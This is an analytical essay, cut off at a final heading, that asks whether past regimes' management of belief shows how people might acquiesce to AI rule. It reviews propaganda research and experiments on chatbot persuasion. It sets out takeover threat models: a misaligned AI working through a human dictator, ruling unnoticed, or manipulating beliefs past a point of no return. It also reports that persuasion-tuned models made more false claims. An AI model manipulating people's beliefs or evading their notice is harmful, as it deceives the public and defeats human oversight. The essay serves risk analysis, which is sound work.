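# Where the Comparison Between Historical Belief Management and AI-Shaped Acquiescence Breaks Down

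## What does the comparison between past regimes and AI claim?

Belief management is the deliberate effort of those in power to shape what the people they rule believe, say or think possible. Rulers have long done this with whatever technology they had. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound on request), gives two examples. The Catholic Church used propaganda methods throughout its domains, especially among Indigenous people in lands that European empires had conquered. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, commissioned a radio set called the Volksempfänger ("people's receiver") to bring broadcasts into German homes. The paper also notes that propaganda can be true, and a ruler who only chooses which true things people hear is still managing belief.

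Hundreds of millions of people now talk with AI systems that can argue a case and answer objections. Some writers on AI risk compare this with how past populations lived for decades under kings, colonial governors and dictators without overthrowing them, which they attribute partly to the rulers' efforts to influence what people believed. They suggest that people might come to live under an AI, or under a few humans who control one, in much the same way. That would defeat a safeguard many people count on, which is that the public would see a dangerous loss of control coming and refuse to go along with it.

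### The argument

No one writer sets the argument out in full. Pieced together from the works that lean on it, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past rulers brought large populations to accept domination.
2. AI can shape beliefs at least as well as past rulers could.
3. People can lose control for good before any harm is visible.
4. Therefore people could accept a loss of control to AI, and pass the point of no return, with no visible catastrophe to warn them.

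The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer recover control, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. Premise 3 is about timing and would hold even if nobody had ever believed propaganda. Premise 1 is less certain than it looks, since scholars disagree about whether people believed past regimes or only obeyed them.

The "could" in the conclusion leaves open how strong a claim the comparison makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes two aims for an argument from analogy: to raise the probability of its conclusion by some amount, or only to show that the conclusion deserves a serious look. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, took the more modest aim in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which asks how a few conquistadors colonised so much of the world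 so quickly. He wrote that the cases do not prove anything about AI, though they are suggestive.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a bolder version of the comparison. It argues that because Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte took over countries, an AI seeking power could help one or more human proxies do the same. The post also gives the case against. A friend of the author held that power works like an efficient market, in which people notice new tricks and push back, and a sceptic could add that the dictators were mostly lucky and that nobody could repeat their rise on purpose. The author replies that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and that an AI could also wait, or could back many proxies and keep only those who make progress. This answers the objection about luck fairly well but is weaker against the friend's point, because most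 people with such ambitions fail, as the author grants, and a list of famous dictators leaves out everyone whom society stopped.

### Four reasons why people do not resist

The word "accept" in premise 1 covers too much. "Acquiescence" is the broader term and means not resisting a power, for whatever reason. It has four sources, each with historical examples.

- Conviction: people regard the power over them as right. The doctrine that God had given kings their power helped kings to deny that they answered to parliaments or popes, an example that Burtell and Woodside (2023) use in *Artificial Influence*, a paper on AI-driven persuasion.
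- Resignation: people dislike the power but think it immovable. After Soviet-led troops ended the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968, many Czechs and Slovaks withdrew into private life.
- Fear: people expect punishment. Stalin's police shot more than 600,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and few Soviet citizens dared to object in public.
- Not noticing: people do not see that power has moved. Augustus kept the Roman Senate and the old offices running while he held the real power himself, though senators, at least, can hardly have missed it.

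Acceptance is narrower, because it requires people to regard the power over them as right or tolerable. It therefore belongs mainly with conviction. Political scientists study something close to it, which they call legitimacy. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler use that word for the beliefs that support willing obedience. They model it as a sense of obligation that leads people to comply, which is absent when someone complies at gunpoint.

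If "acceptance" is replaced with "acquiescence", premise 1 becomes easy to defend, because frightened and resigned populations now count. The conclusion is no weaker, since people who are too afraid to resist can pass a point of no return as surely as believers can. But premise 2 becomes harder to defend, because it is about shaping beliefs. A skilled persuader might make people think a government is just, make resistance look hopeless, or keep people from noticing a change, but making them afraid usually takes something more, such as a police force they have seen at work.

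### Early statements

Premise 3 draws most heavily on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover*, another post from 2020. He defined the point of no return as the day on which people who work to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much, and he argued that it might come years before any AI held political control. He gave three illustrations. In one, rival developers are about to release their own versions of an AI that nobody knows how to control. In another, AI systems earn too much money for anyone to slow them down. In the third, persuasion tools have ruined a society's ability to reason together while AI is still weak at everything else, and rich factions' topics take up so much public attention that no government takes the danger seriously. In all three, people are outpaced, outvoted or distracted without accepting rule by an AI, which suggests that a society need not accept AI rule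 to reach a point of no return. Kokotajlo also allowed that control might be lost gradually over several years.

Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, gave the fullest early account of how AI might persuade people. She began with reasons for doubt. Short political messages have small effects, and evolution should have left people hard to manipulate by strangers they do not trust. Friends and spouses probably change views far more than advertisements do, but one person can spend only so many hours on another, and AI removes that limit. If a person liked a chatbot and talked to it every day, it could pass on opinions that somebody else had chosen without needing superhuman eloquence.

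Ideologies weaken in transmission because children and converts take them up imperfectly. Barnes argued that if AI tutors and companions passed an ideology on almost without loss, an authoritarian state could become very stable. She also placed a point of no return here. Once highly persuasive systems are common, the people who control them could distort any attempt to check whether AI tells the truth. People who had already adopted truthful assistants as filters would have some protection.

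Her confidence was limited. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible well before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance each for a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant. She called these numbers "very made-up". She guessed that the threat was about ten times smaller than that of the standard scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. In her optimistic scenario, citizens of authoritarian countries see through clumsy AI propaganda and keep their real opinions, yet still repeat the party line in public. Even that would count as acquiescence, though without conviction.

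Kokotajlo thought Barnes had made the danger too exotic. In a comment on Barnes's post, he described a world without charming chatbots in which AI only cuts the cost of censorship a hundredfold, so that one censor with an AI assistant does the work of hundreds or thousands, and doubles the average effect of propaganda. He treated populations as territory that ideologies fight over, and expected ideologies with the new tools to take ground from those without them. He admitted that this model was simple, and asked for research that would plot the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda across history. Without those figures, the argument has no measured baseline for "at least as well" in premise 2.

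Burtell and Woodside compared AI persuaders with human ones and described advantages and disadvantages of the AI. An AI can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. It does not tire or worry about its reputation, it can return to a person as often as suits its purpose, and it can draw on its conversations with everyone else. But it has no body or first-hand experience, and people may distrust it because the technology is new or because of the company behind it. Nobody knew whether people would conform to a machine in private as they do to a group of other humans. Burtell and Woodside did not try to weigh the advantages against the disadvantages.

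They also loosened the link with belief management by counting as persuasion any process by which an AI system changes its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 concluded from his conversations with LaMDA, a language model, that it was sentient, though Google did not intend to convince him of that. Barnes had a similar worry about training on customer feedback, which tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. An AI could shift the beliefs of millions of people without anyone intending the result, and the historical record of deliberate propaganda is a poor guide to where those beliefs would end up.

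Later writers disagree about how much of AI persuasion is new. *Authoritarian Recursions* (2025) treats algorithmic persuasion as a parallel to historical propaganda, at greater scale and in finer detail. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) calls AI persuasion that exploits cultural familiarity a qualitatively different form of influence. If the second description is right, the record of radio and pamphlets cannot be used to set an upper limit on what AI might achieve or to predict its success.

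### Two different rulers

"Loss of control to AI" can mean that humans use AI to rule other humans, or that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, rules for its own ends. Burtell and Woodside mention both possibilities, writing that human beliefs might come to depend on the small group who run persuasive systems, or might drift to fit the incentives of the machines.

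The evidence about human rulers includes existing practice, while the evidence about misaligned AI consists only of scenarios. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI cuts the cost and labour of mass surveillance and helps governments censor at scale, in countries with and without an authoritarian past. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) adds that when both sides of a contest can use the best systems, leverage may pass to whoever builds and controls those systems. It also acknowledges that cheap persuasion might help small charities against richer rivals. In one scenario about misaligned AI, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a rogue AI persuades a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages.

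That scenario sits between the two cases, because the population would see a human ruler and have no reason to suspect there was another. A reader of the LessWrong post asked what such an AI would do with its power if it could not run a civilisation without people, and how the result would differ from a chief executive imposing his own values on everyone. Another reader answered that the AI would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and then take over. If that is right, the mixed case is a stage on the way to the misaligned one.

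A human who rules through AI differs from past rulers only in the tool, whereas a misaligned AI would also be a new kind of ruler. Dictatorships have sometimes loosened when the dictator died, as Spain's did after Franco's death in 1975. A human ruler with AI would still die, but an AI might have no natural end. Their motives differ as well. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that future AI will probably have better values than the average human, but that its values are far harder to predict. It is therefore harder to guess how much people would have to complain about under a misaligned AI, and an AI that needed little from humans might not need their acceptance.

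### Which differences count

Any two cases differ in endless ways, so the argument needs a test for disanalogies, the differences that affect whether a conclusion carries over from one case to the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's schema, an analogical argument starts from known similarities between a source and a target, then infers that the target shares a further feature of the source. Here the sources are past regimes, the target is rule by or through AI, and the inferred feature is acquiescence. Many similarities and differences have no bearing on the inferred feature, so counting them does not work. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed instead that the known similarities must be causally related to the inferred feature, and that the target must not have been shown to lack the essential causes found in the source.

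In 1932, for example, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable under English law to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because a consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about its defects. Lifts and cranes both differ greatly from ginger beer, but only the chance to inspect made a legal difference, since the lack of it was part of the reason for the duty.

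Only some of the differences between Goebbels's radio and a chatbot matter to the comparison. The radio came in a Bakelite cabinet and a chatbot comes on a phone, but that is trivial because the cabinet was not why people obeyed the Nazi government. A chatbot can also answer someone who doubts what it says, which the radio could not do. This difference matters because answering people's doubts may affect whether they come to agree.

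A relevant difference between past regimes and AI need not weaken the argument. The usual rule that more differences make a weaker analogy assumes that every difference makes the result less likely in the new case. AI can answer people's doubts, which radio could not. This strengthens the conclusion for AI if it makes persuasion more effective, but weakens it if it gives people more chances to catch the persuader lying. Judging a difference this way requires knowing how the regime produced acquiescence, because the relevant differences depend on whether people were convinced or merely afraid.

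Seven differences touch some plausible mechanism of past acquiescence:

- one-to-one conversation in place of mass broadcasting
- the number of people whom one persuader can reach
- the rival sources of information that people can still consult
- enforcers, such as soldiers, censors and clerks, who can refuse an order
- whether people can see who rules them
- material hardship as a cause of revolt
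- whether the ruler needs the acceptance of the ruled

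## Did past regimes rule by making people believe?

If most people under past regimes obeyed because they were afraid, or because nobody around them was resisting, then history is weak evidence that persuasion alone can make a population acquiesce. Scholars have argued for roughly half a century about why people obeyed. The sceptics have shown that a great deal of obedience needs no belief. More recently, economists have found cases where propaganda did change minds, and they can partly explain when it does.

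### Who believed the ruling ideas?

Marx and Engels wrote that the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas, and later Marxists used the claim to explain why workers in rich capitalist countries did not revolt. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis*, the sociologists Abercrombie and Turner (1978) replied that Marx and Engels had mixed two conflicting theories, one in which each class forms its ideas from its own circumstances and another in which the ruling class gets everybody to think as it does. They thought the evidence went against the second theory, because it was mainly the dominant class that accepted the dominant beliefs.

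Abercrombie and Turner, with Stephen Hill, expanded the article into a book of the same title, published in 1980. Therborn's review of the book, *The New Questions of Subjectivity*, summarizes its argument across three periods. Under feudalism, Catholic family morality helped landowners regulate who inherited land, but the means of spreading doctrine were weak and the peasants were largely unaffected. In early British capitalism, the philosophic radicals (reformers in the circle of Jeremy Bentham) gave the rising middle class its own doctrine, but working-class culture remained largely independent of it. In late capitalism the means of spreading ideas improved, but the ruling class no longer agreed on what to spread, since welfare states and trade-union rights conflicted with older ideas about property. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner concluded that such societies hold together mostly because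 people have to earn a living, which they called, in Marx's phrase, the "dull compulsion of economic relations".

This argument depends partly on technology, so it is less reassuring about AI than it first appears. Feudal peasants escaped the ruling ideas because nobody could reliably deliver those ideas to them, and an AI that talks to people every day would remove that obstacle. Better delivery was not enough under late capitalism, where the ruling ideas still failed to take hold because the rulers did not agree on them. A single dictator with AI, or a single AI, might avoid that disagreement.

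Therborn thought the three had exaggerated their target, which he called a "blown-up balloon", but said it deserved a puncture. He agreed with them that dominant ideologies are usually fractured and that subordinate classes keep much of their independence of mind. About a decade later, Hill himself was less sure of the book's conclusions, writing that Thatcherism, the British movement for ideological renewal in the 1980s, appeared to have challenged them.

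### What people say when the powerful are not listening

The political scientist James Scott came to a similar view from studying peasants, slaves and serfs. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished the public transcript, which is how subordinates and superiors speak and act in front of each other, from the hidden transcript, which is what each group says among itself. For example, a servant might bow to the master at dinner and then mock him in the kitchen. Chantraine (2008), in *Dans le dos du pouvoir*, a French essay on the book, writes that Scott saw life under tyranny less as capture by an ideology than as biting one's tongue in public while resisting out of sight of those in power. In an interview, The Conversation's *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, Scott said that every layer of a group, not only the weak, has its hidden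 transcripts, and gave ordinary politeness as an example of speech that can misrepresent what people think. Most written records preserve the public transcript, so a historian who relies on them will tend to find more consent than there was.

Scott used this distinction to argue against the idea of false consciousness, a mistaken view of one's own interests that suits those in charge. In the thick version of the idea, which corresponds to conviction, subordinate people believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, which corresponds to resignation, they merely think the social order is natural and inevitable. Scott thought the thick version was almost always wrong. He found the thin version more plausible but still doubtful, because people who could see no way out still imagined a world with the ranks reversed, and many rebelled against hopeless odds, which suggests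 that they overrated their chances.

A summary of the book on the website Dissident Voice lists a third, "paper thin" version, in which Scott allowed that real belief might take hold in two situations. In one, subordinates expect to hold power themselves some day, as the young do where elders rule. In the other, rulers isolate people and watch them so closely that they cannot talk freely anywhere, as in some prison camps. Few past rulers could create the second situation outside a camp, but it might spread much further if people bring their private complaints to an AI that reports to the ruler or is itself the ruler.

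Scott's evidence is skewed, because a search for hidden transcripts will turn up dissenters more readily than believers. Secret contempt leaves jokes, songs and stories for a scholar to collect, but sincere belief looks the same in private as in public. Russian peasants who rebelled, for example, often claimed that they were loyal to the tsar and that wicked officials had deceived him. Scott read such claims largely as a useful cover, but the peasants could equally have been sincere, and we can't tell which from their words alone.

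In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explained how a regime can be stable even if nearly everyone privately dislikes it. He used the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not hold. A person deciding what to say in public weighs the outcome she wants, the rewards or punishments that others attach to her words, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. Her one voice hardly affects the outcome, so she mostly weighs the rewards and punishments against that satisfaction, and honesty becomes less risky as more people speak out. Suppose that ten villagers all dislike their governor, but each will criticise him only after two others have. Nobody goes first, so each villager sees nine seemingly loyal neighbours, even though the governor has persuaded no one. Kuran stressed that such unanimity can also break suddenly.

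Kuran thought that hiding objections eventually changes private beliefs too. Children grow up without hearing the objections their parents hide, and an opinion that was once dangerous to voice becomes one that few people ever think of. Fear in one generation can thus lead to something close to conviction in the next, even without persuasive propaganda.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Syria under Hafez al-Asad, who ruled for thirty years until his death in 2000, is the best-known modern case of public reverence without belief. Official rhetoric praised him as a father, a "gallant knight" and even the country's "premier pharmacist". According to Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination*, most Syrians did not believe this, and neither did many of the people who wrote it. Wedeen asked why a government would spend scarce money on claims that nobody found credible. She argued there and in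 *Acting 'As If'* (2003) that the regime gained power by making citizens act as if they revered their leader, whatever they thought.

Wedeen illustrates this with a story she heard during her fieldwork. A senior officer visiting a regiment ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and the men had climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. Another had seen the leader crush the sun in his hand and then light up the sky with his own face. A plausible compliment might have been sincere, but compliments this absurd could only be obedience, and each soldier watched the others obey. Wedeen also found that citizens turned the cult's symbols against the regime in jokes. The performance worked in a country where everyone knew what the state could do, since the army had killed thousands of people in the city of Hama in 1982 while crushing an uprising.

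Huang (2015) tested a similar idea in China. Propaganda on a national scale is expensive, so a government that keeps paying for it shows that it has resources and control to spare, even if nobody likes the content. Huang calls this signalling. He points to *Xinwen Lianbo*, the state broadcaster's evening news, which has kept its stiff format despite many calls for reform. He also compared Chinese college students who had had more and less exposure to political education. Those with more exposure were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime was strong in keeping social order and less willing to join in political dissent. Students with more exposure may also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone does not prove that political education had these effects.

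Huang's experiment in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* gives firmer support. It showed people in China crude messages from a then-current official campaign. The messages could worsen their opinion of the regime but still made them less willing to protest, so acceptance and acquiescence moved in opposite directions. Huang expected that such propaganda could deter dissent in the short term while damaging the government's legitimacy, and that this damage would matter when the government's control weakened.

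People who are not persuaded by propaganda may also decline to protest because they assume that their neighbours have been persuaded. Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, found that propaganda can control dissent better by exploiting what people think about others than by persuading each person directly. The political scientist who writes the blog Abandoned Footnotes (2015) mostly favours the signalling view, but he reports that his students stubbornly resist it because they are convinced that other people believe what they are told. That conviction would help a dictator, and it may also help an AI ruler if the public comes to overestimate how easily machines sway other people.

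Not all Chinese propaganda aims to build respect for the government. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* analyzed over 800,000 posts by state-affiliated media on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and found steady attacks on foreign rivals. An accompanying survey experiment suggested that such attacks raise opposition to democratic reform without necessarily raising support for the regime.

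### When propaganda did change minds

Germany provides two of the most careful studies on the other side. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares support for the Nazis in otherwise similar districts that had good or poor radio reception because of transmitters and terrain. While the democratic Weimar government was broadcasting favourable political news, the Nazis gained popularity more slowly where people had access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and began using radio for his own propaganda. In the election of 5 March, the last competitive one, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, access to radio helped the party instead. Storm troopers were terrorising opponents during the same weeks, but they did so in districts with good and poor reception alike, so terror does not easily explain the difference.

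Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews. Adena and colleagues found that the effect on denunciations was strongest where anti-Semitism had long been common, and that the broadcasts had the opposite effect where it had been rare.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of propaganda half a century later. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7. They counted people as "committed anti-Semites" only if they chose 6 or 7 on all three of the questions specific to Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this standard, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. The gap was 5.8 percentage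 points after allowing for education and other personal characteristics. Averaged over all seven questions, the 1930s cohort scored 0.35 points higher than everyone else, whose average was 3.15.

Nazi indoctrination had a larger effect where prejudice was already common. Voigtländer and Voth matched each town with its average vote for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912, before the Nazi party existed. By their estimates, a town where that vote had been ten percentage points higher would have a share of committed anti-Semites about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s. Among everyone else the difference would be about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern helps answer the objection that the same children also went through bombing, defeat and hunger, because such hardship would not obviously breed more hatred in towns that had voted for anti-Semites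 decades earlier.

Voigtländer and Voth attribute this cohort's extra anti-Semitism to the schools and the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. They infer this by elimination, because the numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in each town did not predict the extra anti-Semitism. Schooling was the same everywhere, so they could not compare towns with and without it. Their finding does not really conflict with the radio study, which measured how a population voted and acted at the time, while the surveys measured the beliefs that people kept from childhood into old age.

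This result has two limits that matter for the comparison with AI. First, about nine in ten people in the most affected cohort were not committed anti-Semites by the strict definition, though some may have hidden their views, since by 1996 Germans had reason to conceal anti-Semitism rather than feign it. Second, the questions were about Jews, and nobody asked these respondents whether they had thought Hitler's rule rightful. The surveys therefore show that a regime can plant a lasting hatred, but not whether it can plant lasting acceptance of itself.

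Rwanda is the hardest case to interpret. In 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the murder of at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority, and a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), urged them on. Because Rwanda is hilly, whether a village could receive the station was close to random. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared reception with the number of people later charged in each village. Across all villages, prosecutors charged about 77,000 people with organised militia violence and 432,000 with individual violence. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage (a typical difference between villages) was associated with 12 to 13% more participation. Reception of another station that did not call for genocide made no difference. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to RTLM.

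Much of the effect spread from person to person. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM added about 6,000 militia members in villages that could hear it and another 16,000 in nearby villages. He suggests that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited face to face in neighbouring villages. The effect seemed strongest where people had little schooling and where Tutsis were a small share of the population.

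It is hard to say what the listeners came to believe, because court records do not distinguish those who were convinced from those who were frightened. The station spread hatred, but it also told listeners that the government would not punish killing or looting. Its message "kill or be killed" was partly a threat to Hutus who refused, and militias and the army did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the campaign.

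Other scholars think radio played a smaller role. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, rejected the view that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide and found effects only under certain conditions. An estimate of 10% is compatible with that. Gordon Danning makes a more basic objection in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, an article for FIRE, an American free-speech group with a stake in the answer. He argues that Yanagizawa-Drott measured only whether people had a signal, which is a poor measure of whether they listened.

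### Sympathy, youth and monopoly

Prior sympathy has the best support of the three conditions that recur in these studies. Both German teams found that propaganda worked best on people in towns that were already sympathetic to its message, and Goebbels believed that it had to fit existing beliefs. Human rulers who use AI would have plenty of old loyalties and resentments to build on. A misaligned AI that wanted people to accept its own rule would have fewer, unless it worked through a human leader or presented its rule as something people already wanted.

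How long a belief lasts depends partly on the age at which a person acquires it. Voigtländer and Voth found strong effects among people aged 6 to 15 when the war ended. Radio also changed adults' behaviour, but the studies of adults cover only weeks or a few years, so they cannot show whether the beliefs outlasted the broadcasts. If AI tutors come to teach children for many years, Nazi schools are a closer precedent than Goebbels's radio.

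Monopoly is the least clear of the three, because few regimes have had a complete one. Nazi schools came near it. Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers, but few villagers could read them, and the rival radio station was less credible, so RTLM dominated without having a monopoly. In German elections, radio hurt the Nazis under one owner and helped them under the next, so who controlled the channel mattered more than the technology. Whether AI would let anyone control a channel so completely depends on what else people can still read and hear.

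### Have dictators moved from fear to spin?

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman make the historical claim most favourable to the comparison with AI. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019) and a later book, *Spin Dictators*, they argue that dictatorship has changed. Many twentieth-century rulers terrorised their citizens openly and killed or imprisoned thousands. Many recent ones win elections, keep a democratic front, and boost their popularity by convincing the public that they are competent. In their account, such a ruler harasses activists, accuses them of invented crimes and encourages them to emigrate, and if he has someone killed, he hides his part in it. In their data, authoritarian regimes become less violent, try harder to conceal the violence that remains, and use official ideologies less. The leaders' speeches resemble those of democratic politicians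 and often discuss economic performance and public services.

In *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), Guriev and Treisman model a dictator whose citizens cannot see directly whether he is competent. They infer it from their living standards, from state propaganda, and from what an informed elite tells them through independent media. If they decide he is incompetent, they overthrow him. The dictator can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying the elite's silence, or police, but this leaves less for living standards. *How Modern Dictators Survive*, a related paper, shows that an incompetent dictator can survive if economic shocks are not too large, and that his reputation can even improve while living standards fall. Buying off the elite and censoring it are substitutes, and both make propaganda more effective.

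Under the theory, people only have to think that this leader is doing a decent job. Persuading them of that is easier than persuading them that dictatorship is right. An AI that gave good advice every day could build the same kind of reputation, possibly without any deceit.

The claim that dictators now rely less on fear faces several objections. Counting visible violence is a poor way to measure the decline of fear when rulers have learned to hide violence, as Guriev and Treisman report. A low count can also mean that earlier terror still works. Syria imprisoned and tortured fewer people in the 1990s than before, but Syrians still remembered the 1982 massacre in Hama. High approval ratings don't settle whether people support the regime, because answering a poll in a dictatorship is a public statement, and Kuran warned that such statements can hide what people privately think. China, the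 most powerful of today's dictatorships, also fits the claim poorly, since the students Huang studied took political education as evidence of the state's strength and were no happier with the state.

Spin may also be a phase that lasts only while times are good. Russia was a leading example of the new type, but after invading Ukraine in 2022 it made "false information" about its army punishable by up to fifteen years in prison. Under Guriev and Treisman's own model, a large enough shock should cause trouble. *Twisted tongue* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) concerns the same weakness in China, where propaganda can build support and deter protest in normal times but is limited during crises and abrupt policy changes.

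### Which kind of acquiescence each case supports

| Case | Main source of acquiescence | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lower classes under feudalism and capitalism | Resignation, from the need to earn a living | Whether Thatcherism won real converts |
| Slaves, serfs and peasants in Scott's account | Fear, with some resignation | How many sincere believers left no trace |
| Syria under Hafez al-Asad | Fear | How much the cult added to the memory of violence |
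| Chinese students | Resignation, from belief in the state's strength | Whether political education caused it |
| Germans schooled under the Nazis | Conviction, about Jews | Whether it extended to the regime's right to rule |
| Rwandan radio audiences | Conviction and fear together | The share of each, and how many people listened |
| "Spin" dictatorships | Conviction that the leader is competent, and not noticing repression | How much fear remains in the background |

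The table has no row for Kuran's villagers because preference falsification, or publicly misrepresenting what one privately wants, can hide any mixture of fear and resignation. It also explains why outsiders so often mistake fear and resignation for conviction.

Conviction appears in three rows of the table, but in none of them is it a belief that the rulers deserve to rule regardless of how they perform. These cases therefore give little support to premise 1 as a claim about acceptance. There are also hardly any historical cases of persuasion working alone. Every dictatorship in the table had police, soldiers or militias, and no study can show whether the population would have stayed quiet without them. The closest thing to a test is Weimar Germany, where a democratic government without a terror apparatus used radio to slow its enemies' growth for a time but still lost the country to them.

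The table has different implications for humans who rule with AI and for a misaligned AI. The humans could rely on fear and resignation, as their predecessors did, and use persuasion as a supplement. A misaligned AI with no forces of its own could not start with fear. It would need people not to notice it, or to think it competent. The dictators who relied most on those two sources of acquiescence are recent, so their record is short, and they still kept police in reserve.

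## Does a conversation with an AI persuade more than mass propaganda?

A chatbot can answer a listener's doubts and also fit its case to that person. A persuader can have either ability without the other, though writers on AI risk often treat them as one thing, "personalised, interactive AI". Experiments also point to a third factor, the amount of information a persuader delivers, which matters much more than personalisation.

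A personalised leaflet for a van driver who opposes a higher fuel tax would mention his van. An interactive persuader would answer his objection that no buses run at five in the morning, perhaps knowing nothing else about him. Either might give him two facts about fuel taxes or thirty. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes two constraints that, until recently, limited microtargeting, the practice of tailoring political messages to individuals or groups. Campaigns had to profile people and write to each of them, and they could not hold a dialogue. Language models may remove both constraints.

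### What personalisation, conversation and information each add

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue one side, and then rated the statement again. The shift, measured as the gap between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation, was 9.4 percentage points in the average condition and 15.2 points among people who had started out disagreeing.

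To measure what conversation added, the researchers had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead. Chatting with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading its message, a gain of 41%. For GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the chats' effect. Some of the rest may come from length, because a nine-minute chat can deliver many more claims than 200 words. A month after the chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

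In two studies on controversial issues in the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that smaller studies had disagreed with theirs, but a small study could easily miss a difference of only about three points.

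The researchers tried three methods of personalisation. The simplest gave the model a participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. The other two trained a model on that material plus nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method ever added more than one point. These results may understate what a ruler could achieve with personal data. Any chatbot learns about people from what they type, so the average measures only the value of knowing things beforehand. Nine facts are also very few compared with what an assistant could gather over years of daily use.

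Information had a larger effect. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both did worse than that basic instruction despite their good reputations. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation among conditions.

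Training after the initial stage also affected how persuasive a model was. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computing power would add 1.59 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart. They also built the kind of reply-picking system that Burtell and Woodside had suggested. For every turn of the conversation, one model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it scored as most persuasive. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government or party would therefore not need the largest AI systems or the cooperation of the companies that build them.

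The more persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because one model told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more convincing. David Rand, an author of the paper, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that needs ever more facts will eventually run out of good ones. The team estimated that combining every setting that increased persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with nearly 30% of the claims inaccurate.

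### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

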